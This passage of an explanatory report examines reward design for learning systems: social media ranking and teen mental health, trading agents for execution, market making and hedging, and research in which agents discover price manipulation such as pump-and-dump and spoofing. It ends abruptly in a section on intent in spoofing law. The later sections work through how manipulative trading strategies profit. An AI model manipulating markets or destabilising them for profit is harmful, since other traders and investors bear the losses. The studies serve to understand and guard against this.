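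An estimate like this depends heavily on how much of the correlation is causal. If p is the share of people exposed to something and R is how many times likelier it makes them to have a condition, the share of cases it causes is

p(R − 1) / [1 + p(R − 1)]

Suppose half of all students use social media more than once an hour and that use causes the whole 36% difference in depression. Then p = 0.5 and R = 1.36, and social media causes about 15% of cases. If half the difference is instead because unhappy teenagers turn to their phones more, or because something else causes both, R is 1.18 and the share drops to about 8%. Adjusting for the factors a survey records removes only some of this uncertainty.

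Meta's experts testified that scientific studies had not definitively established that social media causes mental health problems. A US National Academies report released in December 2023 supports that position, concluding that the research did not show social media changing adolescents' health across the population. Biedscheid thought that Meta's experts had set too restrictive a test and preferred to weigh all the evidence together, including the testimony of doctors and teachers. The legal standard for causation is also lower than the scientific one. Under New Mexico's standard jury instruction, a cause need not be the only explanation for a harm, as long as it is a significant link to it.

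Experiments are better evidence of causation, and they mostly find small average effects. For *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025), Allcott and colleagues paid some users to leave one of the platforms for six weeks before the 2020 American election, and a control group to leave for one week. Leaving improved an index of happiness, anxiety and depression by 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram. The Facebook effect would move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. The participants were adults, and the improvement from leaving Instagram came mainly from women under 25.

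A small average effect can hide serious harm to a minority. If 4% of users improved by a full standard deviation and nobody else changed, the average would also be 0.04. The psychologist Jacqueline Nesi similarly thinks that "addiction" may be the right word for a small number of people who cannot stop despite serious damage to their lives, but the wrong one for the vast majority. Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) quotes Nesi in arguing against the verdicts, and concludes that the lawsuits rest on a mistaken premise. That goes further than Nesi, who argues that a narrower use of the word would strengthen the case for holding platforms accountable.

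### Ranking and the other features

Social media may harm some teenagers without ranking being the cause. The survey data in New Mexico compare heavier use with lighter use, and cannot separate the effects of a ranked feed from those of messages, like counts or bullying by classmates. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) compares American colleges that Facebook reached at different times between 2004 and 2006. Facebook's arrival worsened an index of students' mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations, apparently because students compared themselves unfavourably with others. Facebook did not launch its News Feed until September 2006, so much of that harm probably came from something other than ranking.

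Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) tested the effects of ranking in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* For three months in 2020, they replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one for some consenting Facebook and Instagram users. These users spent much less time on the platforms, which supports the claim that ranking increases use. Their political attitudes did not detectably change. Because the study was about politics, it does not show whether the extra time harms anyone's mental health. A similar experiment measuring sleep and depression in teenagers would be far more informative than another survey.

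To get around Section 230, the state aimed its complaint at how Meta designed and maintained its products, not at what other people posted, as the New Mexico Department of Justice explains. That gave its lawyers reason to stress autoplay, infinite scroll, notifications and like counts, which suit the argument better than the choice of posts does. Huamani and Schuettler quote two researchers who disagree somewhat on how much can be said about each feature. Sophia Choukas-Bradley, a psychologist, was disappointed that the order did not cover autoplay, infinite scroll or algorithmic recommendations, which she considers very important in problematic use. Sonia Livingstone of the London School of Economics said it is unclear which features do most harm, and expects the evidence for any one of them to look weaker than for the combination.

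Notifications are the contested feature with the best-documented link to reinforcement learning. In 2018 Facebook's engineers reported using Horizon, a reinforcement learning platform, to decide whether to send certain push notifications. The reward counted the user's later activity and interactions on Facebook, minus a penalty for each notification sent, and the system compared the estimated long-term value of sending a notification with that of not sending it. The engineers reported that this increased activity more than the earlier system, which predicted immediate responses. The New Mexico findings do not mention Horizon, and it is not publicly known whether Meta still used the method for teenagers in the years the lawsuits cover.

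## How trading agents are trained and what their profit measures miss

A trading agent's reward is usually money, which looks much closer to the goal than clicks or watch time. A fund knows within minutes what it received for a block of shares, and by evening how much it made that day. But a short run of profits may be luck or come from a risk that has not yet caused a loss. Some common measures also leave out costs that the firm's own trades cause.

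Researchers have tested most of these agents in simulators or on records of past trading. The exception is Aiden, which the Canadian bank RBC uses to carry out clients' orders.

### Executing a large order

A fund that wants to sell 100,000 shares has to decide how fast. Selling quickly pushes the price down, while selling slowly leaves the fund exposed to price changes as it waits. Almgren and Chriss (1999), in *Optimal Execution of Portfolio Transactions*, turned this trade-off into a formula. They measure cost by implementation shortfall, the gap between the order's value at the starting price and the cash it actually yields. The trader chooses the schedule that minimises

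E + λV

where E is the average cost, V is its variance and λ (lambda) sets how much the trader dislikes risk.

Suppose that every 10,000 shares the fund sells in an hour lower the price of that hour's sales by 1 cent, and that the price also moves at random by about 10 cents an hour. Some possible schedules are:

| Thousands of shares sold each hour | Average cost | Standard deviation of cost |
|---|---|---|
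| 100, 0, 0, 0, 0 | $10,000 | $0 |
| 30, 25, 20, 15, 10 | $2,250 | $8,750 |
| 22, 21, 20, 19, 18 | $2,010 | $10,500 |
| 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | $2,000 | $10,950 |

Equal sales have the lowest average cost, but selling slightly faster at the start (22, 21, 20, 19, 18) raises that cost by only 0.5% and cuts the variance by 8%. Almgren and Chriss show that, in general, a small shift from the cheapest schedule towards earlier selling reduces variance in proportion to the size of the shift but raises the average cost only in proportion to its square. Any trader who dislikes risk should therefore sell a little faster than the cheapest schedule.

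The example covers only temporary market impact, which disappears after each hour. Permanent impact also lowers the price of everything the fund sells later, but in the simplest version of the model its cost is nearly the same for every selling schedule.

In this model the trader can fix the whole schedule in advance, because past price changes don't help predict future ones. A learning agent might do better by reacting to the order book. Nevmyvaka, Feng and Kearns (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning for Optimized Trade Execution*, tested this on 18 months of records for Amazon, Qualcomm and Nvidia shares. Their agent had two or eight minutes to trade 5,000 or 10,000 shares.

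The state was the time left, the number of shares left and sometimes a few facts about the market. The action was to set a new price for all the remaining shares. The reward was the cash from each sale, measured against the mid-price (halfway between the best bid and the best ask) at the start. When time ran out, the agent had to sell the remaining shares at whatever price it could get. Training worked backwards from that forced sale. The agent first learned what leftover shares would cost at the end, then the best action one step earlier, and so on.

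The simplest strategy used for comparison set one price, waited, and sold any remaining shares at the end. Using only the time and shares left, the learned policy cut trading costs by 27–35% compared with the best version of that strategy. Adding three market variables, including the gap between bid and ask prices, reduced costs by about another 13%. One variable, the imbalance between bids and asks, predicted costs well but improved the policy by only 0.13%, because the best action was the same whatever its value.

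During training, Nevmyvaka and colleagues assumed that the agent's orders did not affect later order books. They dropped this assumption in the tests, where the agent's sales used up recorded bids. But traders in a historical record can't react to a new seller, so the tests still left out part of the agent's market impact. The reward also had no term for variance, which is equivalent to setting Almgren and Chriss's risk-aversion parameter λ to 0. The agent was therefore not rewarded for accepting even a slightly higher expected cost to avoid a large risk.

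Newer work often uses a simulator that includes market impact, so the results depend on how well the simulator models that impact. *Diverse Approaches to Optimal Execution Schedule Generation* (2026) tested a learned policy on 4,900 simulated orders worth $21 billion. The policy lost 2.13 basis points (hundredths of a percent) relative to the starting price, while a standard strategy that follows the market's trading volume lost 5.23, a difference of about $6.5 million. But the impact model's reported R² on new data was above 0.02, so it may have explained as little as 2% of the variation. A low figure is normal because short-term prices are noisy, but the real saving could still be very different from the simulated one.

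### Making markets

A market maker offers to buy and sell shares at the same time and earns the difference between the two prices. If traders accept only one of the offers, the market maker is left with an inventory of shares (or owes shares) and loses money if the price then falls (or rises, if it owes them).

Spooner, Savani and colleagues (2018), in *Market Making via Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on eight months of order-book data for ten European shares. The state included the agent's inventory and how far its offers were from the mid-price. The agent could choose one of nine pairs of buying and selling prices, or trade immediately to reduce its inventory. The obvious reward was profit at each step:

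profit from trades relative to the mid-price + inventory × change in mid-price

Agents with this reward built up large holdings and in effect bet on the direction of the price. The second term was also so large and erratic that it made learning unstable. The researchers therefore subtracted 60% of any gain on inventory from the reward but counted losses in full. Suppose an agent holds 1,000 shares whose price is equally likely to rise or fall by a cent. Its expected profit is zero, but a $10 gain now counts as only $4, so the expected reward is (4 − 10)/2 = −$3 and the agent learns to avoid such bets.

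For HSBC shares, the change turned an average daily loss of 12.45 into a profit of 13.88 on the paper's scale, and cut the standard deviation from 155.31 to 10.60. HSBC was one of the better cases. The standard deviation fell for all ten shares, but average profit rose for only five and fell for the rest. The lost profit may not have been real. The agent rewarded for plain profit did best on Santander, averaging 39.59 a day, but with a standard deviation of 255.68 over 40 test days. The standard error is therefore about 40, so the average could easily be luck.

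It is more common to penalise inventory directly. Cheridito and Weiss (2026), in *Multi-Level Market Making with Reinforcement Learning*, use

reward = cash from trades + change in the value of the inventory − γ × size of the inventory

Here γ is the strength of the penalty, not the discount factor. The middle term values the inventory at the current price, which gives the agent feedback at every step. Without it, an agent that buys shares and sells them ten minutes later would learn only at the sale whether the purchase was good. The intermediate values cancel when the rewards are added up, so the best policy stays the same. Most of the early signals that recommenders use are not guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged.

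The penalty changes the best policy. In the simplest of three simulated markets, with small orders, it cut risk, measured by the standard deviation of profit, by about two-thirds (from 8.20 to 2.81), but it also cut average profit by about a quarter (from 7.95 to 6.03). In a market that included traders who acted on order-book signals, the penalty reduced the standard deviation by only about a third. Cheridito and Weiss suggest varying the penalty with market conditions.

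*Market Making Strategies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared four rewards and likewise found that agents trained on plain profit did much worse on both returns and inventory. But a risk penalty can be too strong. In *Reinforcement Learning for Market Making in a Multi-agent Dealer Market* (2019), an agent with a very large risk penalty set its buy and sell prices so far apart that it stopped trading. Not trading is the safest way to avoid the penalty, but it makes the agent useless as a market maker.

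### Choosing and hedging a portfolio

Fund managers usually judge a portfolio by its Sharpe ratio, the average return (above that of a safe asset) divided by its standard deviation. The ratio describes a whole period, but an agent that learns as it trades needs a reward after each step. Moody and Saffell, in *Reinforcement Learning for Trading*, derived one in the 1990s. Their differential Sharpe ratio measures how much the latest return R raises or lowers the ratio:

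D = [B(R − A) − ½A(R² − B)] / (B − A²)^(3/2)

where A is a running average of past returns and B a running average of their squares. Suppose past monthly returns averaged 1% with a standard deviation of 4%. The next month's reward would then be:

| Return | Reward |
|---|---|
| −3% | −1.0 |
| 5% | 1.0 |
| 17% | 2.1 |
| 30% | 0.8 |

The reward peaks at a return of 17% and then falls, so the agent gets a smaller reward for making 30% than for making 5%. After a return above 17%, it would score higher if it gave away part of the profit. This happens because large gains raise the standard deviation, which the Sharpe ratio counts as risk whether it comes from gains or losses.

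Each month, Moody and Saffell's agent bet on American shares, bet against them or did neither. Its state consisted of its current position and 84 series of financial and economic data. In a simulated test covering 1970 to 1994, it had a Sharpe ratio of 0.83, compared with 0.63 for a version trained with Q-learning and 0.34 for holding shares. Moody and Saffell attribute much of the agents' success to a few periods when they avoided large losses or benefited from high interest rates, including the 1974 oil shock and the crash of 1987. The 300 monthly returns therefore provide fewer than 300 independent tests of the agent's skill.

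Hedging needs a different reward because the aim is to limit losses. A bank that sells an option promises a payment that depends on, say, a share price, and then trades the share to offset the risk. *Deep Hedging* (2018) trains a neural network to do this while allowing for trading costs, and the network beat the standard solution in a simulated market that included them.

*Distributional Deep Hedging* (Cherrat, Kazdaghli and Kerenidis, 2026) sets out the usual formulation. The state includes market prices, the bank's holdings and its profit so far. The action is how much to buy or sell, and the reward is the resulting cash. The agent maximises a measure of risk applied to the final total, often the expected shortfall, which is the average result in the worst 5% (or some other share) of cases. Expected shortfall is unrelated to implementation shortfall.

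Expected shortfall makes training harder in several ways. Only the worst 5% of simulated outcomes count towards it, so the agent needs far more simulations to learn as reliably as it could from an average. It also cannot be broken down into separate steps in the usual way, so the agent has to keep track of its profit so far. And a bank that changes its attitude to risk normally has to retrain the agent. Cherrat and colleagues avoid retraining by learning the whole distribution of profits and applying the bank's risk preference afterwards. Their simulations assume that the bank's trades do not move prices.

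In *Deep Hedging* (2022), Murray, Wood and colleagues, some of them researchers at J.P. Morgan, trained one system for many levels of risk aversion at once. They demonstrated it in a simulated market, so the paper does not show that the bank trades this way. *What Does Deep Hedging Actually Learn?* (2026) warns that results from the learning algorithms common in this field need robustness checks.

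### RBC's Aiden

RBC launched Aiden in 2020. *Aiden reinforcement learning for order execution*, by the bank's research institute, RBC Borealis, explains how it works. A client asks the bank to buy or sell a number of shares within a set time. Aiden's state consists of several hundred features, such as recent price changes, the balance of bids and asks, and how many shares it still has to trade. Its actions are levels of aggressiveness, from trading immediately to doing nothing or withdrawing existing orders. A separate system turns each choice into an order.

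The reward for Aiden's first version is based on the difference between the prices it achieves and the volume-weighted average price (VWAP), the average price of all market trades during the order, weighted by size. The reward is delayed because nobody knows the VWAP until the period ends. The bank trains Aiden in a simulator built from historical data, sometimes with several agents competing.

VWAP is a convenient benchmark because it largely cancels out movements in the whole market. But it includes the order's own trades. If an order to buy makes up a fraction f of all trading, then

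price paid − VWAP = (1 − f) × (price paid − average price in other trades)

Suppose a share would have stayed at $50.00 if a client's order hadn't pushed the price up. The client buys 100,000 shares at an average of $50.50, while other trades average $50.40. If the order is 40% of the volume, the volume-weighted average price (VWAP) is $50.44. Measured against VWAP, the order cost an extra 6 cents a share, or $6,000, but the client paid $50,000 more than at the starting price. An agent judged against VWAP therefore has little reason to avoid market impact that raises everyone's price. The problem grows with the size of the order, so it is worst where market impact matters most.

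In 2022 RBC announced a second version, Aiden Arrival. Barnes writes in *RBC Capital Markets launches Aiden Arrival algorithm* that it aims to reduce the gap between the price achieved and the price when the order arrives. The arrival price is set before the order starts trading, so the order cannot move it, and the gap includes the full cost of the order's market impact.

The arrival price is a much noisier benchmark, though, because the market can move a long way during an order for unrelated reasons. Suppose results vary from order to order by 100 basis points against the arrival price but only 10 against VWAP. By the sample-size formula used earlier for podcasts, detecting a 3-basis-point improvement would take about 17,000 orders in each group with the arrival price and about 170 with VWAP. An agent learns faster with VWAP, but VWAP can hide the cost that clients most want to avoid.

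Outsiders cannot judge how well either version works. RBC Borealis gives no performance figures in its technical account. In its launch announcement, quoted by Markets Media, the bank says that Aiden makes more than 32 million calculations per order, but this measures computation, not trading results. The bank also says that Aiden learns from its actions in real time. This may mean only that Aiden uses the network memory described in the technical account to adapt to recent events, which requires no further training. *RBC eyes AI to bolster FX and rates algos* reports that Aiden is live for shares and that RBC plans to extend it to currencies and interest-rate products.

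### How long it takes to rule out luck

Suppose a strategy has a true Sharpe ratio of S a year. After T years, its expected t-statistic (the average return divided by its standard error) is

t = S × √T

A t-statistic of 2 is the usual threshold for ruling out luck. A strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 0.5, which is respectable for a fund, has only about an even chance of reaching it after 16 years. A strategy with a ratio of 1 has about the same chance after four years. Measuring returns daily instead of yearly does not help, because the average daily return is much smaller relative to its standard deviation.

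If returns follow a normal distribution, a strategy with an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.5 loses money in about 44% of months and 49% of days. An agent rewarded for daily profit therefore gets feedback only slightly more informative than a coin toss. The market may change enough to make the strategy unprofitable before the agent has enough data to learn that it worked.

The problem is much less serious for agents that trade often. Nevmyvaka and colleagues got about 45,000 two-minute episodes from one year of data, while an agent that chooses a portfolio each month gets 12 results a year. This is one reason to trust the evidence on execution more than the evidence on portfolio choice.

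### Losses that have not happened yet

More trading does not help if the record leaves out the worst outcome. Suppose a strategy gains 1 on 99% of days and loses 150 on the rest. Its average daily result is

0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 150 = −0.51

The chance of no losing day in 60 is 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55%. A firm that looks at two months of results will therefore probably see the same profit every day, which makes the Sharpe ratio infinite. About 8% of such strategies would still have no losing day after 250 trading days.

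A trader who sells options that pay out only in a crash collects small premiums until the crash comes, and then has to pay out. An agent trained on a calm period will learn that selling them earns a profit without risk. The profits in its data are real and the data include no crash losses, so the agent can learn this without exploiting a loophole.

A risk-sensitive reward helps only if the loss appears in training. The worst 5% of days for this strategy contain one losing day for every four winning ones, so its daily expected shortfall is (−150 + 4)/5 = −29.2, and any cautious agent would avoid the strategy. Calculated from 60 days without a loss, the expected shortfall is +1. A simulator can include crashes missing from the recent record, but its designers have to decide how often they occur and how bad they are.

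### The best of many backtests

A backtest applies a strategy to past data to see how it would have done. Developers usually run several, varying the inputs, the reward, the network and the random starting point, and keep the version that does best.

Suppose a developer tests many versions of a trading strategy, none of which has any skill, and their results are independent. Over five years, the measured Sharpe ratio of each will typically differ from zero by about 1/√5, or 0.45, through luck alone. The best of 100 versions will have a ratio of about 1.1 on average, and the best of 1,000 about 1.4. There is a 90% chance that at least one of 100 will have a t-statistic above 2. Versions usually resemble each other, which makes these figures smaller, but developers can try far more than 1,000.

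The usual precaution is to test the chosen version on later data. Spooner and colleagues, for example, used one set of data for training, another for choosing settings and a third for the final test. This works only while the final data remain unused. If a developer changes the agent after a disappointing result and tests it again on the same data, those data are now being used to choose the agent too.

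Selecting the best of many strategies can inflate results even in a test as long as Moody and Saffell's. If 100 independent strategies were each truly no better than holding shares, with a ratio of 0.34, the highest ratio measured over 25 years would still average about 0.84. This doesn't explain their result, because they reported the majority vote of 30 training runs, not the best run. But a reader needs to know how many designs a team tried to judge how impressive a ratio of 0.83 is.

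### Measures that are harder to game

Finance researchers have proposed "manipulation-proof" performance measures, which a manager with no special knowledge cannot expect to raise just by rearranging trades. The Sharpe ratio is not manipulation-proof, since a manager can raise it by giving up very large gains, or by taking less risk after a lucky start to protect a good record.

The average of log(1 + return) avoids both problems. It rises with profit, so a gain of 30% scores 0.262 and a gain of 5% scores 0.049. A loss lowers it more than an equal gain raises it, and each month's score is independent of earlier results. Because the scores add up, an agent can use them as an ordinary reward. More cautious versions use a function that penalises losses more heavily.

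Even these measures miss losses that have not happened yet if the firm calculates them only from past results. Suppose the strategy with hidden losses starts each day with capital of 1,000, so that it gains 0.1% on most days and loses 15% on the rest. Its true average score is about −0.0006 a day, so it correctly ranks below holding cash. But its score over 60 days without a loss is +0.001 a day. The measure removes the incentive to take hidden risks only when the firm calculates it from all the possible outcomes.

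### Harm to the firm and harm to the market

Noise, hidden losses and overfitted backtests mainly hurt the firm that runs the agent, or its clients, so the firm has a strong reason to fix them. It has less reason to worry about costs to other traders, and none of the rewards described here includes them. An agent can do well on every measure above and still harm the market, most obviously if it learns to manipulate prices or to avoid competing with other agents.

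*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) reviews research on how high-speed trading, which does not necessarily involve reinforcement learning, can harm investors. When news changes the value of a share, the fastest firm can trade against offers that others have not yet updated. Each firm has to invest in speed to avoid losing money this way, but once they all do, none gains an advantage. Investors pay for this spending through wider gaps between buying and selling prices.

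The penalty on inventory could have a similar effect in a crisis. When the market becomes volatile, a single market maker is prudent to sell its holdings and widen the gap between its buying and selling prices. If most market makers learn to do this, few will be left to buy when everyone else wants to sell. In the Flash Crash of May 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. According to studies that Aldridge cites, high-speed traders amplified the fall as offers to trade disappeared, but did not trigger it. Researchers have not shown that learning agents behave this way together, and tests that replay historical orders could not show it, because the other traders in them never react.

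A firm cannot end the speed race by changing its own agent's reward, since a slower agent would lose money to faster ones. Exchanges can change the rules instead, for example by collecting orders for a short interval and matching them all at one price, so that orders gain nothing by arriving a microsecond earlier. But no trade can then reveal new information between auctions. When Taiwan's stock exchange moved from such auctions to continuous trading in 2020, it became easier to trade small and medium-sized companies' shares, and their prices became more efficient, but faster traders took more of the gains.

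## Trading agents that learn to manipulate prices

Market impact is normally a cost to the trader, because buying raises the price of the shares still to be bought. But it also raises the value of the shares already held. In some markets, a trader could therefore buy shares, sell them all and keep a profit that comes only from the price moves those trades caused. Financial economists call such a round trip price manipulation. The legal meaning is broader and includes misleading other traders with false orders. An agent rewarded only for profit has no incentive to avoid either kind.

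### How a round trip can profit from its own impact

Suppose a trade of size v permanently moves the price by θ√v, up for a purchase and down for a sale, and also has a temporary cost of κv². A trader buys 4 units in 16 lots of 0.25, then sells all 4 at once.

Each purchase raises the price by θ × √0.25 = 0.5θ, so the last one leaves it 8θ above its starting level. The trader bought on the way up, at an average of 3.75θ above the start. The sale goes through before its own permanent impact, so the gain is 4 × (8θ − 3.75θ) = 17θ. The temporary costs are 16 × 0.25² × κ = κ for the purchases and 4² × κ = 16κ for the sale, which leaves

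expected profit = 17θ − 17κ

If permanent impact is linear (θv instead of θ√v), the purchases raise the price by only 4θ, and the same trades earn

expected profit = 8.5θ − 17κ

At κ = 0.75θ, the trader gains 4.25θ with square-root impact and loses 4.25θ with linear impact.

With square-root impact, the 16 small purchases move the price up by 8θ, but the single large sale moves it down by only 2θ. With linear impact, the rise and the fall are both 4θ. Every round trip in the linear model earns (θ/2 − κ) times the sum of the squared trade sizes, so none is profitable when κ exceeds θ/2. With square-root impact, a trader can overcome a high temporary cost by making every trade smaller, because this reduces the cost faster than the gain. Even at κ = 3θ, the pattern above makes a profit if the trader cuts every trade to less than a ninth of its size.

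The profit comes from whoever buys the 4 units. At κ = 0.75θ they pay 5θ more than the starting price, although nothing about the company has changed. In a real market, other traders might notice the steady buying and sell into it, but these formulas don't include that response.

### An agent trained on 500 round trips

Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, put a learning agent into a simulated market of this kind. They adapted Almgren and Chriss's model so that permanent impact grows with trade size to the power 0.1, so a trade ten times as large moves the price only 26% further. They set θ at 0.0001 and κ at 0.0003. The agent had 21 steps, could trade up to 15 units at each, and had to start and finish with no holdings.

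The agent saw only its holdings, the step number and the current price. It was trained with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a method that uses two neural networks. One estimates the long-term value of each possible trade, and the other learns to choose the trade with the highest estimate. Over 500 simulated round trips, the agent went from a mixture of buying and selling to consistently buying at each of the first 20 steps and selling everything at the last step.

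The researchers compared this with a conventional approach, which assumes the correct form of the model, estimates its impact parameters from 500 or 5,000 simulated orders, and calculates the best round trip. They also tested two strategies that used the true parameters. One was the best that a numerical optimiser could find, and the other bought at one constant speed and sold at another. The table gives the average cash from 1,000 new round trips, in ten-thousandths of a unit of money. For the strategies with estimated parameters, the figure is an average over 100 repetitions of the whole procedure. An asterisk marks a single strategy whose average was significantly above zero.

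| Strategy | Volatility 0.0020 | Volatility 0.0030 | Volatility 0.0168 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning agent | 5* | 5* | 11 |
| Estimated parameters, 500 orders | −1,071 | −2,562 | −5,942 |
| Estimated parameters, 5,000 orders | 13 | 1 | −4,082 |
| True parameters, two speeds | 13* | 14 | 32 |
| True parameters, optimiser | 23* | 25 | 48 |

With 500 orders, the conventional approach lost money at every level of volatility, because its estimates were poor. At the middle level, for example, it estimated the exponent as 0.79 instead of 0.1. With 5,000 orders, it beat the agent at low volatility, though it had ten times as much data.

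At the middle level, only the agent made a statistically significant profit. Tsaknaki and colleagues also describe the profits of two other strategies as significant, but their figures don't support this. The two-speed strategy had a p-value of 0.07, and the approach with 5,000 orders passed the test in 5% of repetitions, about the rate expected by chance. The agent earned less on average than the strategies with true parameters, but its results varied much less because it traded in smaller amounts.

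At the highest volatility, no strategy made a significant profit. The test may have included too few round trips to detect one, even if the agent had learned a profitable strategy. In this model, volatility does not change the expected profit of a fixed sequence of trades, but it makes that profit harder to detect. The spread of the agent's results grew in proportion to volatility, which suggests that it traded similarly at all three levels. If it earned 0.0005 per round trip with a standard deviation of 0.0434, it would need about 30,000 round trips for its average profit to be two standard errors above zero.

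The highest level overstates the volatility of Microsoft shares, on which the researchers based it. The figure of 0.0168 is the volatility over a whole order lasting 0.39 of a day, but the simulation applies it at each of the 21 steps. Spread over the steps, it would be about 0.0037, close to the level at which the agent made a significant profit, so the result is less reassuring about real markets than it seems. On the other hand, the impact exponent of 0.1 makes manipulation unusually profitable. By the paper's formula, the best two-speed strategy would earn only about 5% as much with an exponent of 0.5, which corresponds to square-root impact.

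### The sign of the reward

A purchase of v units at price S costs money, so its cash flow is

−Sv − κv²

The reward printed in the paper is

Sv − κv²

The price term has the wrong sign, so the agent gains reward by buying and loses it by selling. In the example of 16 purchases and one sale, the cash profit is 17θ − 17κ, but the printed reward adds up to −17θ − 17κ. An agent that maximised this undiscounted total would do better not to trade.

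Tsaknaki and colleagues explain that the agent buys first because it seeks the trade with the highest immediate reward, and that trade, S/(2κ), is positive. When they reversed the sign of the price term, the agent sold first. They treat this as an explanation of the direction of trading, which doesn't affect expected cash because the model is symmetrical.

But the remark also weakens the claim that the agent discovered manipulation. The expression S/(2κ) does not contain θ, so an agent following it would buy even if its trades had no permanent impact, and the rules then required it to sell at the end. In this market, buying at any steady rate below about 0.14 units a step and selling at the end makes a profit on average, so an agent could pass the test without learning why the pattern works. The reversed reward matches the cash flow but has a related problem. With a discount factor of 0.99,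 selling early and buying back late looks attractive even if prices never move, because the cost of buying back comes later and counts for less.

The printed formula cannot be the full explanation either. At a price of 1, it would make the agent buy 1,667 units a step, far above the limit of 15. The spread of the results implies purchases of about 0.05, so the code may differ from the paper. The tests measured actual cash, so the learned strategy does make money in the simulated market, but it is still unproven that the agent chose it because its own buying raised the price. Retraining the agent with permanent impact switched off would help settle this. If the retrained agent still bought for 20 steps and then sold, the original agent had not discovered manipulation.

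### Manipulation supplied by the designers

Earlier simulations differ in how much of the manipulation their designers built in. In *Learning Unfair Trading*, Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard (2015) built in nearly all of it. They studied spoofing, which is misleading others about supply or demand by placing large orders that one intends to cancel.

The simulated trader moves around a small grid, where each square stands for a different mix of two contracts. A shortage of willing sellers blocks one route to the most profitable square. The trader can take ordinary actions, such as buying a contract, or a "manipulative" version of each (spoofing), which shifts the obstacle. When both kinds cost the same, spoofing was among the best actions in most squares. From one square, the trader could reach the goal in two steps by spoofing, compared with four by trading honestly.

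Martínez-Miranda and colleagues chose a grid in which manipulation could be profitable, and they acknowledge that it might not be in others. Their model shows when a trader who already knows how to spoof would do so, and that large enough fines would stop it, but it cannot show that a program would invent spoofing. The model in *Spoofing and Price Manipulation in Order-Driven Markets* (Cartea, Jaimungal and Wang, 2020) cannot show this either, because its trader has spoof orders available from the start and weighs the gains from using them against an expected fine.

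### A pump-and-dump that nobody programmed

In *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?*, Mizuta (2020) gave the program no trading strategy. The program was a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of candidates by keeping the best, recombining them and making random changes. This is not reinforcement learning, but it also searches for whatever earns the most. Each candidate was a list of 800 actions, each of which was to buy one share, sell one share or do nothing. The simulated market also contained 900 ordinary traders, who reacted partly to the share's underlying value and partly to recent price trends.

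After 1,500 generations of 10,000 candidates, the best list began with heavy buying, which raised the price. The trend-followers kept pushing the price up after the program slowed its own purchases, and the program sold to them at the higher price. Traders call this a pump-and-dump. When Mizuta ran the search on fixed past prices, which the program's trades could not change, the program instead bought shares priced below their underlying value.

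The program discovered manipulation, although Mizuta had supplied the trend-followers it exploited. Every candidate faced the same market with the same sequence of random events, so the search produced a list of trades suited to that sequence rather than a policy the program could use elsewhere. Mizuta ran the full experiment only once, arguing that one example was enough to show that such a discovery is possible.

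An agent trained on historical market data has little chance to learn manipulation, because the other traders in the data never react to it. A simulator in which other traders react is more realistic, but it also lets the agent learn to exploit those reactions. Trend-followers are an obvious target. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) describes research on how informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate them.

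### Spoofing without a spoofing action

Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas, in *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, asked when spoofing would be the best strategy for a market maker whose program has no action labelled as spoofing. At each step the program can place a small or large order to buy or sell, trade immediately, or do nothing. Its inputs are its inventory and whether the order book is buy-heavy, sell-heavy or neutral. A buy-heavy book has more than twice as many shares at the best bid as at the best ask. The reward is trading profit minus a penalty that grows with the square of the inventory.

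A program that wants to sell can first place a large order to buy. This makes the order book buy-heavy, which other traders take as a sign that the price will rise, so more of them buy immediately. The program then places its sell order, which is now more likely to find a buyer. These actions are manipulative only as a sequence.

The researchers prove that this sequence is optimal for some sizes of the inventory penalty if sell orders are more likely than buy orders to be matched in a buy-heavy book, and less likely in a sell-heavy one. They tested both conditions on Nasdaq data from April 2023 for Apple, Amazon, Cisco, Intel, Microsoft and Tesla, and both held for all six. For Intel, an order to sell at the best ask had a 24% chance of being matched within five seconds in a buy-heavy book and a 10% chance in a sell-heavy one.

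The proof concerns the best strategy, and Cartea and colleagues assume that a learning program will find it. They also assume that a large order makes the order book imbalanced, though they show that the two conditions are still sufficient if this merely happens more often than chance. The Nasdaq data show how traders respond to ordinary imbalances, but traders might respond less to one created by a single suspicious order.

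The model also understates the risk of spoofing. If another trader accepts the large order, the market maker's inventory changes by only one unit, the same as with a small order. In a real market, the spoofer could end up with thousands of unwanted shares. The researchers find that a program with a high enough inventory penalty will not spoof, so a more realistic risk would probably make spoofing optimal in fewer cases.

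### The Bank of England's warning

*Financial Stability in Focus*, published by the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee in April 2025, says that an advanced trading model might learn that it makes more money when markets are under stress, and then act to make stress more likely. It adds that manipulation or collusion might emerge without the human manager intending it or knowing about it.

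A trading agent could accept a loss while it destabilised a market, then profit from the volatility. This would be the trading counterpart of user tampering, in which a recommender changes its users to get more clicks later. To learn this strategy from experience, the agent would need many examples of market stress and enough influence to affect how often stress occurs. Real crises are rare, so an agent is more likely to learn it in a simulator. None of the simulations described above tested whether an agent would cause a crisis.

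The Bank of England presented this as a scenario for a future in which models trade with more autonomy. Its industry contacts were experimenting with autonomous trading, but such models did not yet appear to be widely used. In a 2024 survey of British financial firms, only 2% of AI uses across all their activities were fully autonomous.

Jonathan Hall, a member of the same committee, had made a similar argument in a personal capacity in 2024. Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?* reports his concern that trading algorithms could learn to amplify shocks. He also said that the manager who deploys a harmful algorithm will be held responsible. This is harder to ensure when the law requires proof of intent.

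### Why intent is a poor test

American commodities law defines spoofing as bidding or offering with the intent to cancel before execution. This definition suits human traders. *Hedge fund founder faces five years in prison for extensive market spoofing* (Appel, 2026) reports on a spoofing case.

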